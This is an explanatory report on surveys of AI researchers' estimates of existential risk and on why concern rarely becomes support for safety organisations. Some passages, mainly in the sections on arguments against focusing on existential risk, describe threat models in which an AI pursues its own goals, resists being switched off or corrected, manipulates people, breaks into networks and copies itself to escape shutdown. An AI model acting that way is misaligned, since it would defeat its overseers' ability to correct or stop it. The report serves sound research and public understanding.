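# AI researchers' views on existential risk and their support for safety organisations

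## What is meant by experts, existential risk and support

Some researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its own future. Several organisations exist to prevent that, and they need staff, donors, public backers and research partners who understand the technology. Most surveys measure only what AI researchers believe about the danger, not what they do for these organisations.

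In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field put nine statements about AI to 111 academics, company engineers and safety researchers, roughly a tenth of the 1,090 people who got the questionnaire by email. (Field gives no fieldwork dates, but the project ran during a summer fellowship, probably in 2024.) 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". A respondent could agree with that statement and, without inconsistency, never give money to a safety organisation, apply for a job at one or sign a letter. Nor would the respondent have to think the risk is large, since 43% agreed in the same questionnaire that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

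An opinion about "AI safety" from 2015 and one from 2026 may concern quite different organisations, because the field has grown and now includes government institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up AI development, but within a few years he had turned it towards AI's dangers. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2005, a researcher who wanted to help had hardly any organisations to choose from. In August 2015 the charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the field, and its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists five small non-profit or academic bodies. MIRI took in $1.24 million in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran on about $1 million a year. According to GiveWell, mainstream computer scientists paid the subject little attention until early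 2015, when many prominent ones signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asking for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Britain held an international AI Safety Summit in 2023 and set up its own institute, and other countries followed. The largest AI companies now also employ their own safety teams.

### Existential risk, catastrophic risk, AGI and alignment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (one person, one region or the whole world) and by intensity. People can recover from "endurable" losses or find ways to live with them, while "terminal" losses kill or permanently cripple them. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and would "either annihilate Earth-originating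 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A large death toll alone does not make a risk existential. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. His later paper, *Existential Risk*, still covers both extinction and permanent curtailment but specifies the potential for "desirable" development, so people with different values could disagree about which futures count.

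The second half of Bostrom's definition is important for AI because many of the feared outcomes leave people alive. U.S. law omits that half. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", with a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. A future in which machines hold power permanently and humans live on as their dependants is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but at most a global catastrophic one under the U.S. statute.

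"Catastrophic risk" is an even looser term. It means a risk of very large harm that may fall short of extinction, and writers set the threshold differently. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the largest AI developers, sets a low one. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The death of everyone alive would be about eight orders of magnitude larger than fifty deaths. Field's paper defines AGI and alignment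 but not catastrophic risk, so the 77% may include both people who had extinction in mind and people who were thinking of a bad industrial accident. One respondent complained that people usually picture rogue AI when the real danger is slow structural harm to society.

Researchers often give their view of existential risk as one number, P(doom), the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Field cites 99% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, and effectively zero for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI.

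Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ between surveys. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, which GiveWell quotes, asked about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Field's definition requires AI to be better than the best human scientists at science, engineering and mathematics research. Somebody could reasonably expect AI to meet the first definition within ten years and never meet the second, so claims that AGI is far off are hard to compare across surveys.

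Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Field's glossary refers instead to "human values and interests", which is a stricter standard, because a system that faithfully carries out a criminal's plan would meet only the first definition. In Bostrom's best-known illustration of how alignment can fail, which GiveWell retells, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. GiveWell adds that such a system may understand what its makers wanted and still pursue the flawed goal they gave it.

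### Who counts as an expert

The term "AI experts" refers to at least five groups, which differ in what they know and what they stand to gain or lose.

Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences are the easiest to survey because their names and papers are public. The largest surveys draw on them, and most of Field's mailing list came from NeurIPS, one of the main conferences. These researchers know how current systems work, though usually within a narrow specialty. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison of them to software developers, who are not automatically experts in computer security. Company engineers build and run the systems that people use, and work for firms that sell them.

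Safety researchers study the danger directly, but many chose the work because they were already worried, so their agreement with the case for concern is weak evidence of how well it persuades others. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers in Field's sample averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap is large, even allowing for the safety group's small size (about ten people) and the fact that most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

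Prize-winning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton (Nobel Prize) and Yoshua Bengio (Turing Award) get most of the press coverage, but they are a small, non-random sample. Company heads such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic know about unreleased systems and have a financial interest in how the public sees AI. These categories overlap. Hassabis is also a Nobel laureate, and in 2015 Amodei was one of the two scientific advisers GiveWell relied on for its review of AI risk.

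Governments pick experts in another way. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science with guidance from over 100 experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, who disagreed about how severe the risks may become. A headline that "experts" fear or dismiss extinction could be accurate about only one of these groups.

### Safety organisations and company teams

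A safety organisation is a body whose main purpose is to reduce severe risks from AI. Five kinds matter here.

MIRI is a research non-profit that chooses its own research programme and is funded by grants and donations. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, studies dangers to humanity, and AI is prominent among them. It has the university's academic standing, but a host university can withdraw its support, as when the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024. METR, a non-profit in California, independently tests what the newest AI models can do, but it needs the companies' consent to test unreleased models.

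The UK AI Security Institute, a government institute, houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It also provides funding, including seed grants for projects to protect societal systems, worth up to £200,000 each and up to £4 million in total. Singapore also has an institute. Its website hosts *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

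Of the five, FLI is the closest to a campaign group, though it also makes grants. The note accompanying Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) on FLI's website describes FLI as a think tank with more than 35 full-time staff. In September 2026, FLI reported on a New York forum it had co-sponsored, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. A researcher might be willing to work with the Cambridge centre but not to take part in this kind of lobbying, or the reverse.

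Working on a safety team inside an AI company is different from supporting an independent safety organisation. Members of such a team can work on unreleased models with computing power that few outsiders can afford. But the company's main business is to build and sell AI, and its executives decide what the team may publish and whether its findings delay a product. SB 53 also makes some of the work mandatory, by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Researchers who join these teams are working on safety, and some will see that as the most useful thing they could do, but counting them as supporters of safety organisations would make the independent organisations look better supported than they are.

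### Four forms of support

Support can mean money, work, public endorsement or cooperation, and these cost very different amounts.

Money is the simplest form of support to measure. The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the $10 million that launched FLI's research grants in 2015, and few researchers could give on that scale. For most researchers, working at a safety organisation is the biggest sacrifice, because it can mean lower pay than in industry and time away from an academic career.

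Endorsement, such as signing a letter, takes minutes, and it can be hard to tell what the signer meant. The 2015 letter linked to a research document in which loss of control was one item among many, and GiveWell was unsure whether the signatories saw themselves as backing research on it. GiveWell argued that this hardly mattered. If they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without much thought, the people best placed to examine the danger were perhaps not examining it, which was also a reason to prepare. But the first case is some evidence that the danger exists, while the second shows only that nobody competent has checked. Hinton and LeCun both signed, and LeCun later put the chance of catastrophe at practically nothing, so the signatures alone show very little about what the signers thought of the risk.

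Cooperation is the remaining form of support, and it includes writing papers together, reviewing research, sharing data or models, sitting on a panel and taking a grant. It requires the least agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had contributors who disagreed about how bad things could get but worked with the same secretariat inside a government safety institute. FLI's first call for proposals drew over 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total, about ten times what Musk had given. Some of the applicants were surely worried about AI, but researchers also apply for grants because they need the funding.

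### From belief to support

Between thinking that AI is dangerous and helping a particular organisation lie at least five judgements:

1. The risk is real.
2. It matters more than the other problems that compete for the same time and money.
3. Work done now can reduce it.
4. This organisation does such work well.
5. I should be the one to help.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. The 77% in Field's survey accepted something close to a weak form of the first. Many people reject the second: 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, a view someone can hold while granting that the danger would be real once AGI arrived.

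GiveWell's review considers the third step in some detail. In 2015 GiveWell thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so later researchers, with a better idea of what they were facing, might do all the important work and make early efforts redundant. But it also noted that many researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of human-level machines within ten years, that a mature research field takes years to build, and that much of the work would help with nearer problems anyway. It considered whether supporting the field might bring on premature regulation, and guessed that more careful attention to policy would make that less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that capabilities have improved faster than many experts anticipated, so anyone who stopped at the third step in 2015 because there was plenty of time has less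 reason to stop there now.

The fourth step requires judging a specific organisation and its methods. GiveWell listed its five organisations without recommending a donation to any of them, and noted that MIRI's research involved more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most work in machine learning. A machine-learning researcher could accept the first three steps and still be unable to judge the quality of a MIRI paper.

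The fifth step is easy to overlook. Krakovna, writing for FLI in May 2015, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who had compared prominent researchers' views and found that sceptics and believers wanted nearly the same thing: no panic, no bans, and "a couple of bright people" working on the early parts of the problem. She found this encouraging, and it is encouraging as agreement on the third step. But once a couple of people have started, thousands of other researchers can fully endorse the plan without changing their own work.

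Modest losses at each step add up. If 80% of the people who reach each step go on to the next, to use an invented figure, about a third of those who began would end up supporting the organisation. At 60% per step, 8% would, even if a majority continues at every step and no one is hypocritical. Real people do not take the steps in order, and some skip the early ones. For example, a mathematician may join a safety organisation because the problems are interesting, without being much worried about extinction.

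## Why accepting a risk need not lead to supporting an organisation

Two researchers can give the same probability of catastrophe and still differ by orders of magnitude in their estimates of how much good their help would do. Rough numbers can illustrate this, but they leave out the incentives and psychology that may also keep worried people from helping.

### How much good a year of work would do

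By expected-value reasoning, which weights each outcome by its probability, a person should support an organisation when:

*probability of catastrophe × share of it that work now can remove × the organisation's contribution per unit of support × value at stake > value of the best other use of the same effort*

The organisation's contribution is the fraction of the removable risk that one unit of support takes away. A unit could be a year of work or a fixed-size donation.

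Suppose that Ana and Ben are machine-learning researchers who each see a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone. Their estimate is not unusual. Half of the respondents to a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a 5% or higher chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Ana and Ben are both considering working for a year at the same safety organisation.

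| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 5% | 5% |
| Share that work now can remove | 20% | 2% |
| Part of that reduction due to one extra year of work | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Resulting fall in the probability of catastrophe | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion | 800 | 0.8 |

Ben is ten times less hopeful than Ana about the problem and expects the organisation to achieve a hundred times less with a year of his work, so his estimate of the lives he would save is a thousand times lower. If each could save ten lives in expectation by spending the year some other way, Ana should take the job and Ben should turn it down. A third researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 0.5% but shares Ana's other estimates would expect to save 80 lives. She has a much stronger reason to help than Ben does, although a survey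 would record her as the sceptic.

The value at stake is also debatable. Counting the people who would otherwise live in future centuries could multiply both results by thousands and lift Ben's well above ten lives. But it would do the same for work against engineered pandemics, so if Ben's alternative is a job in biosecurity, the estimates for both options would rise. Some people also distrust any calculation in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a smaller benefit they are sure of.

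Ben may not trust his own estimates. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio estimates the danger by multiplying probabilities. Since nobody knows them for sure, he recommends averaging the product over a range of values, for example from a poll of experts. If Ben does something similar and gives a 10% chance that Ana is right, his average rises from 0.8 lives to about 81, and he should take the job. If he also gives a 10% chance that the organisation will do as much harm as Ana expects it to do good, the two possibilities cancel and his average falls back below one life. He would have some reason to fear such harm, since MIRI's original purpose was to speed up AI, and some philosophers argue that, under certain assumptions, safety measures increase the danger.

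Few people do this arithmetic explicitly, but if they reason roughly this way, P(doom) alone should be a poor predictor of who gives money or changes jobs. Supporters should differ from equally worried non-supporters mainly in thinking that the problem is tractable and that the organisation is good at its work.

### Everyone benefits, but the helper pays

By Ana's calculation, she has a reason to help only if she cares about strangers. Her year of work lowers everyone's chance, including her own, of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in ten million. If she values her own life at $10 million, her private return is worth $1. At the same value per life, the total benefit to eight billion people is $8 billion. If the job pays $50,000 less than one in industry, she alone bears that cost.

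Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each person does better by leaving the work to others, even when all would gain if everyone helped. Bengio's July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* applies the same logic to companies and their wealthy backers. For them the danger is an externality, meaning a harm that falls on everyone else, as it was for fossil-fuel firms and makers of dangerous drugs such as thalidomide. Bengio adds that a perfectly coordinated humanity would not strictly need to solve alignment, because it could agree not to run any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing uncontrolled AGI. But actual companies and countries each have their own objectives, and one that holds back alone gives up its lead without stopping the others.

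If this explanation is right, support should fall as it asks more of people, with many signatures, fewer donations and very few career changes. Researchers should prefer rules that bind everyone over sacrifices they make alone. Greater alarm should make little difference. If Ana raised her estimate from 5% to 50%, her private return would rise only to $10. A good salary or a publishable problem should attract more people than a frightening argument.

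Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, since many people vote, give blood and donate to charities from which they get nothing. It also does not easily explain why a worried researcher would not even sign a letter, unless signing would harm the researcher's reputation among colleagues.

### Whose job it is

Researchers may also feel that preventing harm is somebody else's responsibility. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in summer 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and report some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for how people use it. Nearly a quarter of the worries respondents described in their own words concerned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use, which happen after a model has left the laboratory. Yet two thirds agreed that the people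 who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. These findings are compatible if respondents who write theory papers took "people who create AI systems" to mean large companies.

Bengio seems to have kept to something like this division for decades. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that for most of a career that began in 1986 he gave no thought to the harmful uses of his results, which seemed purely academic and far from human abilities. He never thought to ask whether some knowledge might be dangerous.

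Researchers who think like this are likely to support rules for companies and users more readily than limits on research. They will probably be glad that safety organisations exist but feel no particular duty to help them. This division of responsibility suits misuse much better than loss of control, because a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen can be blamed, but nobody downstream can take responsibility for a system that escapes its developers' control. Researchers who worry about loss of control will probably find it harder to regard safety as other people's work.

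### Certainty and distance

People who work closely with a technology may be wary of large claims about it because they know how often it fails. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance, plotted uncertainty against distance from where people produce the technical knowledge. Uncertainty is high among the producers, who have seen the awkward test results and made the judgement calls. It is lowest, in the "trough", among people such as programme managers, who are committed to the technology but take the producers' results on trust. It is very high among people who are alienated from the institutions behind the technology or committed to a rival one. MacKenzie rejects the simple expectation that those closest to a technology trust it most and those ignorant of it fear it.

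Applied to AI, the curve puts hands-on researchers among the uncertain, so they should give hedged and widely varying answers about AI's future. Company executives, investors and enthusiastic customers would be in the trough, and the executives should sound sure of themselves. Critics of the industry would be on the far side and should distrust what they hear. The curve does not show whether these critics will worry about extinction, because it concerns confidence that a technology works as its promoters claim. A person who doubts that might fear an accident or might dismiss the warnings as advertising.

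Other work on science and technology supports the idea that distance matters. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) examines transplants of animal tissue into people, and argues that expectations vary with how new a field is and how closely people are involved in producing its knowledge. Myanna Lahsen found a more complicated pattern among climate modellers. Producers were hard to separate from users, because people at many sites build the models, and some users were better than the modellers at spotting a model's faults. Producers and users are also hard to separate in much of AI research. A university researcher who adapts a company's model is both, and may never have seen the training data.

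O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it, as MacKenzie's curve implies. Their survey is weak evidence for this, since they did not ask the same questions of executives or investors, who should be the most certain according to the curve. Hinton and LeCun should both be unsure under this theory, since they are pioneers of the field, but LeCun clearly is not.

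### Habits of mind in machine learning

Some people in the safety movement think that researchers with moderate worries do little because of four habits of mind. One is confusing cautious prediction with cautious action. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in 2001 with a toll bridge. A careful revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, while a careful engineer assumes ten times the expected amount, most of it heavy lorries. Bengio uses an example from 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction and that the conservative response was to play the possibility down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the conservative response was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions.

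Another habit is to wait for an unmistakable signal before worrying. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no such signal will arrive, because any evidence of danger will be open to dispute. Nobody wants to look panicky, and each person takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. Researchers also tend to treat AGI as one more machine-learning system. The harmlessness of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is reassuring about AGI only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and few researchers would claim outright that they are. People who would be horrified by the destruction of a single real city also discuss extinction as if it belonged to films or myths, because it is so abstract.

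A critic of this account disputes its assumption that researchers believe the probabilities they report and then act on them badly. According to the critic, many researchers have no settled probability of extinction. They will give a number on a questionnaire, but they doubt that abstract argument can support a strong conclusion without direct data, so they do not plan for extinction. The critic contrasts them with officials who did not recommend face masks early in the COVID pandemic. Those officials thought masks might help, but were too cautious about acting on that possibility.

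Bengio's description of his field gives this reply some support. He says AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments before they draw a conclusion, but nobody can collect statistics on machines more intellectually capable than people, because nobody has experience of them. Estimating the danger requires the kind of reasoning social scientists do, and most AI researchers have little practice with it. He concludes that they should take precautions anyway. Whether they agree depends largely on whether they count an argument without experiments as evidence.

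The two accounts lead to different predictions. If researchers hold real beliefs but act on them timidly, they should become more willing to act when respected colleagues speak up or when somebody describes the danger concretely. If they make up their estimates on the spot, the estimates should shift with the wording of the question, and laboratory demonstrations of AI systems misbehaving should persuade them much more than philosophical arguments do. A made-up estimate of 5% is also a poor input to an expected-value calculation.

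### Bengio's change of mind

So far Ana and Ben have been trying to estimate the risk fairly. Someone who has spent a career building AI has a reason not to, and Bengio thinks this affected him.

Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling advanced AI. He understood the argument intellectually but still felt good about his work. He believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would benefit greatly long before then. Designing safety mechanisms also seemed difficult, because the systems that needed them would probably be quite unlike existing ones. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, and was "quite content" to continue his own research. He now describes this as "looking the other way".

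When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then seemed to improve at deliberate reasoning, probably without any fundamentally new design principle. He had been working for over two years on a training method that might close the remaining gap. He shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed a letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

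Bengio says people want to think of themselves as good and find it painful to consider that their work might contribute to something terrible, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he already knew some of the arguments about the risk from books and conversations, but did not take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years.

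Bengio's recollections do not establish whether his motives or a lack of evidence kept him from changing his mind sooner. He changed it just after the technology changed, and a researcher with no pride at stake might have waited for the same evidence. Testing for motivated reasoning would require comparing equally knowledgeable people with different things to lose. If motivated reasoning affects their views, people who earn their living by advancing AI should rate the danger lower, and their views should shift when they change jobs. The gap that Field found between safety researchers and company engineers fits that prediction, but it would also appear if worried people chose safety jobs. Safety researchers also have a bias, since their salaries and reputations depend on AI being dangerous. Bengio warns of self-serving bias on both sides of the debate and includes himself.

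A worried person who can explain why sceptics doubt the risk still needs to answer their arguments, because people can have bad motives for correct beliefs. Yampolskiy (2021), for example, looks in *AI Risk Skepticism* for the root causes of scepticism, draws parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests interventions to reduce it among AI researchers.

### Arguments against focusing on existential risk

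*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments that critics make in the press and tests each premise. Most of the seven researchers work in philosophy departments, and Uuk is at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk. They count only risks of human extinction as existential, and they do not claim that any particular critic holds every premise.

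Their summary gives two reasons for concern. People might misuse AI or have accidents with it, for instance by making a pathogen more deadly than any natural one. An AI system might also pursue goals of its own. It is hard to specify exactly what we want, and almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. If such a system could also improve its own intelligence, it might far exceed human abilities, and attempts to correct it would then probably fail.

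Many researchers never get to those details because they think AGI is too far off to worry about. Bengio, unlike Swoboda and colleagues, treats this as a separate argument. He replies that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. He also points out that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. This is a good reply to somebody who is confident that there is plenty of time, but it is weaker against the objection GiveWell considered, that later researchers will know better what they are facing.

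#### Distraction

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and the loss of privacy, by raising investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turning companies and legislators towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these effects and add that attention is not always zero-sum, since concern about one risk can increase concern about others. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

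Swoboda and colleagues' reply is more convincing for society than for an individual researcher. Newspapers can cover both loss of control and biased medical software, but time a researcher spends on one is not available for the other. Someone who thinks biased medical software is more urgent can accept everything the reply says about public attention and still decline to join a safety organisation.

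#### Human frailty

The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the premise that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, malice, ignorance or poor regulation. If so, reducing those failings reduces the risk. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human failings are always necessary for disaster. Separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly and produce something dangerous only when their results are combined. A defender of the argument could call the lack of coordination a failing too, but by that standard human failings cause every technological disaster, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the extreme scenarios that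 defenders would set aside. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance with superintelligence, and that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is some reason to doubt human judgement.

These are good reasons for somebody to study takeover scenarios, but they do not show that any particular researcher should, because work on misuse, accidents and regulation would still reduce part of the risk. A person persuaded by the argument might reasonably support a government institute that tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, and give nothing to MIRI.

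#### Checkpoints

Other critics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but argue that people will have many opportunities to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in Noema in July 2023 that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for energy and chips, so it would want to keep them alive. It would need a fully automated economy to do without them, and people could reconsider at each stage of automation. They also argued that it could kill large numbers of people only if it had access to the right infrastructure, such as weapons. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI were trying to exterminate them and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself,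 mainly because of malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this follows from the definition they use, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, including persuasion and planning. Critics can accept that and still deny that such a system would appear suddenly. If weaker and clumsier systems tried the same things first, people would have warnings, and some of the later checkpoints might work.

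Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities have appeared in large models without warning, and developers understand little about how these models work internally. Competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When FLI called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading company joined.

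Richards and his co-authors expect researchers to help at these checkpoints by working on tangible present-day problems, without making extinction a global priority. That view is a reason to refuse to sign a statement about extinction, but a much weaker reason to refuse to help an organisation such as METR, since a checkpoint is useful only if somebody tests the systems that reach it.

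## Surveys of how likely researchers think catastrophe is and how they rank it

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. But when a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers in 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, although each suits a different side of the argument over how alarmed the field is. The most likely explanation is that many researchers think an AI catastrophe is possible but worry more about other things.

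### Who takes the ESPAI and what they answer

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The team looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found 20,066. The earlier rounds covered only two of the conferences. The team did not judge who was an expert, so a student with one paper on image compression counted the same as Bengio, who took part.

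The invitation described the subject vaguely and did not mention risk, to avoid attracting or repelling people because of their views on it. In a small trial, a $50 reward raised the response rate substantially, so the team offered it to everyone. 2,778 people, 15% of those with working addresses, answered at least some of the questions.

Each respondent gave a probability for one of three outcomes, chosen at random. All three involved "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so they fairly closely match what this report means by existential risk.

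| Outcome in the 2023 survey | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The mean is the average, which a few very high answers can pull up. Five people who said 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as in the top row of the table. The real answers were also widely spread, with the middle half covering 19 percentage points. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least 10%. A 5% chance of extinction is therefore a poor summary of AI researchers' views, since some think the danger is negligible and others think it is enormous.

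It is also a poor summary because the probabilities respondents gave cover disempowerment as well as extinction. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction. A number of them wrote comments about other outcomes, which is some evidence that extinction was a small part.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. They assumed that machines able to outperform people at every task would one day exist, and divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least 5% to extremely bad ones. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremes.

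AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied (10%), and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The median for the general question in the top row doubled from 5% to 10%, but because people like round numbers, a median can jump that far when a few percent of respondents change their minds. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and some of that could reflect differences in who replied. With all three versions pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

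The earlier survey rounds also suggest that estimates change slowly. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general extinction question, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 15.7%.

Expectations about timing have changed much more. In 2022, researchers' combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. By the end of 2024, that date had moved 18 years earlier, to 2042, while the mean probability of catastrophe had risen by less than three percentage points. A shorter wait leaves less time to make AI safe, so one might have expected a bigger rise. Perhaps respondents do not think extra time would help much, or perhaps they answer the two kinds of question without connecting them.

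### Whether the questions produce the answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who fear extinction. Some also required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion, and he would have preferred a careful analysis of specific risks and of policies to reduce them.

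His complaint about the assumption applies to the question on long-run effects but not to the general extinction question, where someone who thinks such machines are impossible could enter 0%. His complaint about alarming conclusions is stronger. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so only an answer very close to zero would be reassuring.

O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, object to forecasting questions in general. They think the ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. In their view, asking researchers for probabilities reveals little about how varied and uncertain their opinions are, and leaves them no room to describe the risk in their own way. They also point out that the organisation behind the ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

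The ESPAI's data give the critics some support. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those asked the general question, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. The mean also fell from 16% for extinction or disempowerment to 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, a broader category, when respondents had to make their percentages add up to 100%.

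The questions on timing produced a larger discrepancy. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues report the gap but do not know what causes it. It was still 56 years in the 2024 round.

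The most worrying example is a 2023 study by Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues cite. It gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to express AI's existential risk as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to the ordinary wording. If AI researchers reacted the same way, 5% would become about 1 in 20 million, and most of the case for concern based on this survey would disappear.

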